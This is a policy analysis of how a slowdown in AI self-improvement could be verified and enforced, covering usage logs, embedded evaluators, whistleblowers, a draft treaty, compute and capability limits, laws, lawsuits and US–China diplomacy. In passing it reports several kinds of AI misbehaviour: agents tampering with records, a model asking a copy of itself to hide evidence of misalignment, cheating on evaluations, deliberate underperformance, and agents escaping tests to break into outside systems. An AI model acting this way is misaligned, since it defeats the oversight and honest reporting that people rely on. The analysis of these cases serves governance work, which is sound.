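Checking the model's usage log would probably catch a company that openly used the new model to help develop its successor. It could miss an employee who used the model through an ordinary customer account. The log also has no transcripts of sessions whose data the company has promised not to keep. No log records what an engineer remembers from permitted safety work with the model, and some of that may be useful for the next training run.

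Full recursive self-improvement is harder to check, because an approval in a log doesn't show that anyone understood the change. Anthropic's September proposal for public measurements covers how well people oversee its agents, how it divides its computing, and AI's share of the research. An evaluator could also test understanding directly by picking twenty changes from the last training run and asking whoever was responsible to explain them. If nobody could explain most of them, people would no longer be taking part in any useful sense, even if they had approved every change.

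The AI might interfere with the logs, as OpenAI's agents did with other records during the Hugging Face attack. In a June evaluation of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) mentioned incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. Inspectors therefore need logs that agents cannot alter.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators can ask staff about a gap in the records. Amodei calls embedding them the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

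Until recently, outside evaluators had much weaker rights. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's June post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR changed none of its conclusions, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing from it.

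On October 15, Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. A Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, says the team's six members received company computers and a place to work. They can use nearly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their analyses.

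OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people; Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models; and Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks and safety practices | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto, but Anthropic can redact |
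| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models try to subvert their developers' control | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then test its monitoring | Samples of saved models, training records and alerts from that run | Subject to OpenAI's rules on confidential information |
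| Transluce at OpenAI | Review OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models, including at least one that is internal only | Nothing on internal-only models; OpenAI may request other redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitor and debug training by studying the inside of models | Model internals | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the programme falls well short of the promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four assessors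 seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The scope of OpenAI's assessments is a bigger obstacle to verifying a slowdown than the limits on access. The four assessors will study alignment, monitoring and the inner workings of models. Their published tasks do not include measuring how OpenAI divides its computing power, how much of the research AI does, or when a new model starts capability work. If OpenAI promised a waiting period, it would have to widen these tasks before anyone could confirm that it was complying. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models would also make checking harder, because those models may be doing research before the public knows they exist.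 Transluce will at least give its unredacted report to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The evidence that would best convince a rival may also be the evidence that would help it most. Anthropic redacted information from METR's report that it said "could accelerate other AI developers". Such redactions seriously hinder public debate about risk, but they are less of an obstacle to checking a simple rule. An evaluator could confirm that a model did no capability research during its first fourteen days without revealing anything about the research. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could give each company this assurance about the other if its task at OpenAI were widened.

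Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI would try to undermine human control. This is a strong objection to certifying that a model is safe, but a weaker one to certifying that a company has paused a training run, so evaluators may be able to confirm that a pause has begun long before they can confirm that the condition for ending it has been met.

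### Employees who report violations

A company that wanted to deceive its evaluators would also have to keep its staff quiet. Suppose 50 employees know about a violation and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it within a year. The chance that at least one reports it is 64%, and it rises to 98% if 200 employees know.

Self-improvement weakens this safeguard. If AI does most of the work and only five people know about the violation, the chance that anyone reports it falls to 10%. The method therefore becomes less effective as research needs fewer people and full recursive self-improvement gets closer.

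Employees also need to know what counts as a violation and whom to tell. California's SB 53 protects some people who report catastrophic risks, but a person who breaks a confidentiality agreement to reveal an early start to capability research might not qualify. Embedded evaluators could give staff someone to tell other than the press. At OpenAI, however, employees can't have a substantive conversation with Apollo Research unless they have prior approval or the company already knows about it. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. That could alert the public, but employees who fear for their jobs may never talk to Apollo.

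### The draft treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues combines most of these methods and is the most complete design for checking compliance with a moratorium across countries. Much of it covers verification, because the two leading members, the United States and China, don't trust each other.

The limit of 10²⁴ operations applies to a model's whole training, and runs as small as 10²² would be monitored. A lower limit of 10²³ applies to post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, so a developer could not keep improving an existing model indefinitely.

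Countries would locate their AI chips and move them into facilities that inspectors could monitor. The rule would apply to any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about half a million dollars in 2025. By the calculation above, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations, so a group small enough to escape monitoring could not break it quickly. Inspectors would also monitor the factories that make the chips.

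The treaty would ban research on more efficient training methods, as well as research that makes the treaty harder to verify, such as ways of spreading training over many small sites. Governments could learn little about this research from chips, so they would rely on intelligence agencies, interviews with researchers, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Countries could respond to a violation first with measures such as trade restrictions and, in the extreme case, could sabotage or destroy the chips of a government that refused to stop.

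The ban on research is probably the weakest part, because large data centers are visible from outside but a better training method can start as a few equations on a whiteboard. Governments would have to watch researchers closely, limit what they publish, and decide which ideas are dangerous before anyone has fully tested them. This would severely restrict scientific freedom, and governments might still miss an important advance.

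If China believed that an American data centre was breaking the treaty and the United States denied it, the right to destroy chips by force could lead to the war that the treaty's supporters hope to avoid. Better inspections would make mistaken accusations less likely, but both governments would have to let foreigners into facilities that may do military work.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. In 2025, they thought their design would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it then, but that advances in AI could make it less effective. Lifland cites the design as a possible model for a deal with China, so its dependence on computing limits would matter for such a deal too.

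### What happens to a fixed ceiling when methods improve?

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave the clearest evidence so far that a ceiling on computing can miss frontier models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) accompanied a disclosure that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than that, and many had used considerably less. According to a Chinese account of the article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan attributes most recent gains to better algorithms. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ operations, even if nothing else restricted its research.

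If a frontier model needs fewer chips than people thought, that looks like very bad news for international agreements that rely on computing, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026). Some of those plans would let researchers publish better training methods, on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every group of chips large enough to use them. That assumption is less safe if smaller groups of chips are enough.

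Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" released models need not include the strongest ones. He guessed that Claude Fable 5 might have needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that new methods in 2026 made training about three times as efficient. If both guesses are right, a developer could now build an equally good model with about 10²⁶ operations.

The table shows what would happen if training methods became three times as efficient every year. The last column gives the number of H100s needed to train the model in one year.

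| Years from now | Effect of a 10²⁶ run, in today's operations | Operations needed to match a model that needs 10²⁶ today | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 8,000 |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 2,600 |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 880 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 290 |

A ceiling that stays at 10²⁶ therefore permits stronger models every year. To hold capability steady, regulators would have to cut the ceiling by two-thirds each year, and inspectors would have to find ever smaller groups of chips. After a little more than four years, a model that now needs 10²⁶ could be trained within even the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴. This explains why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as training, although their treaty then depends on the research restrictions, which are the hardest part to verify.

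Kaplan still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning. Dean and Larsen propose limiting all the computing that a company spends on research, which would also slow the discovery of better algorithms, since these come partly from experiments. Such a limit should stay effective longer than one on the size of each training run, though it too would weaken as companies learned to run more useful experiments on the same chips.

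### Measuring capability instead

Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had suggested in November that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If a model gives the correct next fragment of text a probability p, its loss on that fragment is −log p, and the pretraining loss is the average over many fragments. Because it measures the result of pretraining, the loss falls with better algorithms as well as with extra chips. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

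But the loss misses whatever a model learns later. 机器之心 gives these figures for four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined score from many tests:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against losses below 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of o3's advantage over GPT-4o came from reinforcement learning.

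The loss is also easy to manipulate. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but it gives a probability of zero to any text containing a Z. Since −log 0 is infinite, a single Z in the test text would make its average loss infinite. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one, such as a slight change to the last stage of pretraining. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on loss as one part of a slowdown, along with competent auditors and limits on research into better algorithms. Without those research limits, companies could accumulate unused discoveries and advance very quickly once the limit on loss ended.

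Kaplan's other concern is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed task can teach a model to cheat. Among four recent models with similar later training, those with stronger pretraining behaved better in Anthropic's automated tests, with misalignment scores falling from 3.19 for the weakest to 2.67 for the strongest. This is weak evidence, because there were only four models and the strongest was also the most likely to suspect it was being tested. If Kaplan is right, his argument also applies to Anthropic's own delay, which covered pretraining but not reinforcement learning.

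He would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and add three other measures: what the model can do after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Evaluators would need access to unreleased models to take these measurements. Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3 on its index, while Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest released model, scored 179.4. A limit that applied only to released models would have missed that difference.

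Kaplan argues that companies are less likely to manipulate a capability score, because they would have to sell a worse product or lie. But that commercial penalty does not apply to a model the company never sells. A developer could test an internal model without its best tools, or the model might deliberately underperform. Evaluators would have to run the tests themselves and try hard to get the model's best performance.

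They would also have to agree on how to score the results. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated on many tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider either number a robust measurement.

A capability limit would need rules about cheating, tools and doubtful results before the first test, or the company and its evaluators would argue about them afterwards. Evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI at the companies' invitation. If they found a model had crossed a limit, they could tell the company and perhaps the public, but they could not make the company stop.

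## Who could compel a developer that will not hold back?

None of the American laws written for frontier AI lets an official stop a company from using its models to build better ones. They mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing. But some of these duties apply before release, which matters because a company can improve its AI for months without selling anything.

### What the state laws require

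California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers catastrophic risks from a frontier model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". A risk is catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish a framework for managing such risks. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the framework must cover the company's internal use of frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) adds that developers must send a state agency their assessments of the risk from that use, normally every three months.

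Under California law, a company whose unreleased model did most of its research would have to assess the danger and report it to the state, but could then continue. The law restrains a company more if it has already promised to restrain itself, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. If Anthropic wrote its 14-day wait into its framework, starting early would become illegal. But the law doesn't require a company to promise a wait, and a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The fine is also small, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to owe it.

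SB 53 may not apply to some of the most important models. According to Kaplan's December disclosure, some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less computation than the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden companies to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. None of these states came closer to having the power to stop a deployment, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the amendments removed the prohibition. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended Act as closely tracking California's law. The final Act also lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes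 AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, though developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours.

New York gave its financial regulator broad authority to write and enforce rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The regulator could probably demand more detailed reports without new legislation. A waiting period would be a much bigger step, and a company would have a good argument that the Act doesn't authorise it.

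Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors can report problems but can't halt the research. The audits start in 2028, and by then the best models' time horizons will be about twelve times as long if they keep doubling every 3.6 months.

### Europe's research exemption

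The European Commission has stronger sanctions. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

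It is unclear how far this power extends to research. The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. In October, The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) reported that some lawyers think this exemption covers the tests from which the two companies' agents escaped.

One reply is that the Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess risks that stem from development as well as from sale. Another is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which might describe a test in which AI agents broke into another company's computers. But OpenAI never meant to test its agents on Hugging Face, so a court would have to decide whether an accident can turn a laboratory test into a real-world one. Reuters reported on December 4 that the Commission planned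 to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. Those investigations may settle the question.

Even if the Commission wins that argument, its main power is to bar a model from the European market. The developer could still use the model for research in San Francisco. A company that hoped to sell the model's successor in Europe would have a strong reason to cooperate, but one that cared more about reaching superintelligence first might accept losing those sales.

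| Law | In force | What it requires inside the company | Could it stop or delay self-improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | A published framework, regular reports on internal use, incident reports within 15 days | Only if the company's own framework promises a delay |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | No, unless new rules go further |
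| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Much the same, with annual audits from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act | Commission's powers since August 2026 | Risk assessment, though the research exemption is disputed | Indirectly, by restricting sales |

### Bills that would forbid it

California's SB 27, which would impose a waiting period and cap research computing, is one of several bills that would restrict self-improvement directly. In September, Representative Ro Khanna described a federal bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that it would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their objectives or shutdown controls on their own, until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. The agency would also license training, and employees who disabled a kill switch could face criminal charges.

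The bill's scope could depend heavily on the words "on their own", which come from a summary of it. If they also limit the ban on self-improvement, a company could let a model write all its training code as long as an engineer approved each change. If they don't, the ban could cover even a single line of code that makes training 5% more efficient. The Beijing red line has much the same gap.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar published a broader bill on September 23. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the most advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the bill.

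The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to deceive people or to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Existing models can deceive people, and a coding agent can often edit the software that runs it. Read literally, the ban would therefore cover products that people already use, although Casar said the bill would not pause all AI. The department would have to define these characteristics to make clear what is banned.

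Cappelletti thought the bill faced long odds in a Republican Congress. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027, so Sanders and Casar may at least get hearings. But as Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) points out, any bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

### Asking a judge to stop it

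Rather than wait for Congress, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco on November 12. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts order a company to end an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. It lists five practices as unlawful, beginning with recursive self-improvement. By November 13, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

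Much of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) consists of the companies' own warnings. It quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's stock-market filing, which told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. (Khanna's bill would require AI companies to carry extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. If the filing is right, that clause could work as a ban, depending on how much cover the government demanded.)

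These quotations show that the executives knew of a danger, but a judge also needs a practice that is already illegal or unfair enough to stop, and nobody has passed a law against recursive self-improvement. The complaint's list of incidents may help the nonprofits more. It describes agents that gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Unauthorised access is already illegal in many places. But a judge persuaded by the incidents might order better containment, because it is a narrower remedy than a freeze.

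The suit could also do harm by discouraging warnings. If judges treat a chief executive's warnings as evidence against the company, lawyers will advise other chief executives to stop giving them.

### Can rivals agree to slow down?

Eight weeks earlier, customers had sued four of the same developers for the opposite reason. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes a proposed class action by four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They argue that the companies formed an illegal agreement on September 12, when Amodei called for a slowdown and the leaders of the other three publicly agreed. They say subscribers will get less for their money as a result.

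American competition (antitrust) law forbids rivals to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn the most harmful kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, without considering whether they had any benefits. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition. An agreement to improve products more slowly looks like a limit on output. If its purpose is safety, the companies will want a court to consider safety as well.

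The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defense in 1978, holding that companies can't justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Amodei's case for a coordinated slowdown is partly that competition makes AI dangerous, so the precedent is a serious obstacle.

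The subscribers still have to prove that there was an agreement. Companies are allowed to copy a rival's public decision, and none of the four named a date or a rate of progress on September 12. Their later pauses also differed in kind and timing. The suit looks weak on these facts. It would look much stronger if the companies met privately and agreed on how fast each could go, which is roughly what the second step of Amodei's plan requires.

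A company that pauses alone avoids most of this antitrust risk. Irving's proposal, in which the company resumes training unless its rivals join, is riskier. That condition gives rivals a reason to follow, but it also makes the pause look like an offer, and regulators have sometimes punished companies for publicly inviting competitors to collude.

Governments could let developers coordinate on safety without breaching antitrust law in several ways. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Hardly any of the competition experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) wanted Congress to write an exemption. The most common view was that existing law would be adequate if regulators gave some guidance, for instance through a business review letter,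 in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it means to challenge their plan. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

A letter like that would reassure companies about government enforcement but would not bind private plaintiffs, so the four subscribers could still sue. An exemption passed by Congress could protect the companies from both the government and private plaintiffs, though Congress would have to describe the permitted agreements precisely enough to exclude a cartel. The legally safest course is for a legislature to impose the slowdown itself. Under SB 27, each company would wait because California required it to, whatever its rivals thought.

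### Who should set the pace?

In June, OpenAI wrote that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. This is reasonable, because companies that profit from speed should not decide how much risk everyone else bears. But the principle constrains OpenAI little for now, because the democratic government with the most power over it has chosen not to set binding limits.

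Anthropic combines voluntary steps with calls for legislation. Amodei presents the company's waiting period, evaluators and delay as first steps towards complying with the legislation he wants, and hopes other companies will copy them. He admits that this approach works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field. If no other company copies these steps and Congress passes no law, they restrain only Anthropic.

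The White House prefers self-regulation. Basu reports that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" when they signed the Accord. At the United Nations the week before, he had opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Under voluntary commitments, each company decides how much risk is acceptable. Casar objected that this "is not how this works in any other industry".

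Some critics suspect that the companies want rules in order to protect themselves. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were seeking "barriers to entry" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* attributes a similar complaint to the administration. From a different political direction, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Brakel, of the Future of Life Institute, wants binding oversight but insists that governments must not shield the companies from liability in return.

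The suspicion is more plausible for some rules than for others. A licence that every developer needs before training would favour companies with large legal departments. Amodei's waiting period would apply only at or near the frontier. A start-up could use its new models immediately and might catch up, so the rule would be a poor way to keep out newcomers. An exemption from competition law is easier to abuse, because the leading companies could agree to spend less on research while charging the same prices, and outsiders would struggle to tell this from caution.

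A rule can still be good if its supporters benefit from it. A chief executive may want a slowdown both because it is safer and because it saves billions of dollars. Legislators can reduce this conflict of interest by writing the limits themselves and refusing the exemption. That would also test whether the companies still support a slowdown on those terms.

### When the developer has a government behind it

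None of this helps if a government wants its companies to continue. Other countries can then only persuade it, offer it a deal or put pressure on it. In the autumn of 2026 they mostly tried persuasion.

| Statement or arrangement | Who has joined | What it commits them to |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 21 | Leaders or ministers of 20 countries, and the president of the European Commission | Nothing binding |
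| US–China incident hotline, September | The two governments | Reporting incidents, with no limit on development |
| Paris Call, November 9 | Six countries and ten companies at first | Shared evaluation methods and published results, with no deadline |
| Guterres's appeal, November 23 | Nobody yet | Nothing; it asks countries for a framework within a year |

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies for mandatory testing before deployment and asks governments to share reports of serious incidents. Its most ambitious request is that UN members "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. The signers include Germany, Singapore and Kenya, but not the United States or China. The call does not mention self-improvement, although Türk's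 letter a week earlier had asked for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement.

In the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), the signers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agree to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the findings that are not sensitive. They also promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. This promise requires nothing of a company that operates where there are no such standards, so it has the least effect in the United States, where most of the leading developers are.

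On November 23, a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados took up the leaders' September call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. The same day, UN secretary-general António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, as Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports. He can raise the subject with governments but can't make them agree. A year is quick for diplomacy, but at its present speed Anthropic could produce several new models in that time.

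### Would China stop?

The hotline, which came out of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, could still prevent a disaster. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack by the American government, and a quick explanation could stop them from retaliating. But a hotline doesn't slow AI development. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wanted an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards", and the two governments have not announced one.

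Chinese officials have begun to describe the danger in terms that Bengio or Hinton might use. In November, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival (Qiushi, 2026, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. According to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026), the country's economic planning agency also said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.

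Neither statement commits China to slow down. A country that is behind gains from any pause that stops the country ahead, so Beijing might publish such warnings whether or not it believed them. Still, the essay appeared in a journal read mainly by party officials, an odd place for a message intended only for Americans. If Chinese leaders fear losing control, they may be willing to stop once they are confident that the United States has stopped. They can't have much confidence now, when Trump says America is leading "by a lot" and will keep it that way.

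Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement because they think China would continue and take the lead. Amodei rejects a pause partly for the same reason. This is a strong objection to a long American moratorium, because China's best open-weight model is only about three months behind and a ban lasting years would far outlast that lead.

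The argument that a delay would let China catch up is much weaker against a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expected to delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. The United States could probably lose two months and remain slightly ahead even if China did not slow down, though the margin is thin and outsiders don't know how good China's unreleased models are. China's developers might also slow down when America's did, because they learn from American models and have trouble buying the best chips. Export controls on those chips give the United States more time to be careful, but also give China reason to doubt that an American offer to cooperate is friendly.

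A permanent or open-ended stop would require both the United States and China, and even that may not be enough. As training methods improve, other governments will eventually be able to build what the two countries agreed not to build. The moratorium would then have to include those governments or end.

The need for China's agreement is not a good reason for Congress to delay legislation. A president who offered China a pause today would have no law designed to impose one on OpenAI or Anthropic, and would have to rely on emergency powers that no court has tested on AI research. A law that let the government halt training, but took effect only when China accepted inspections, would give American negotiators something to offer without making American companies give up their lead.
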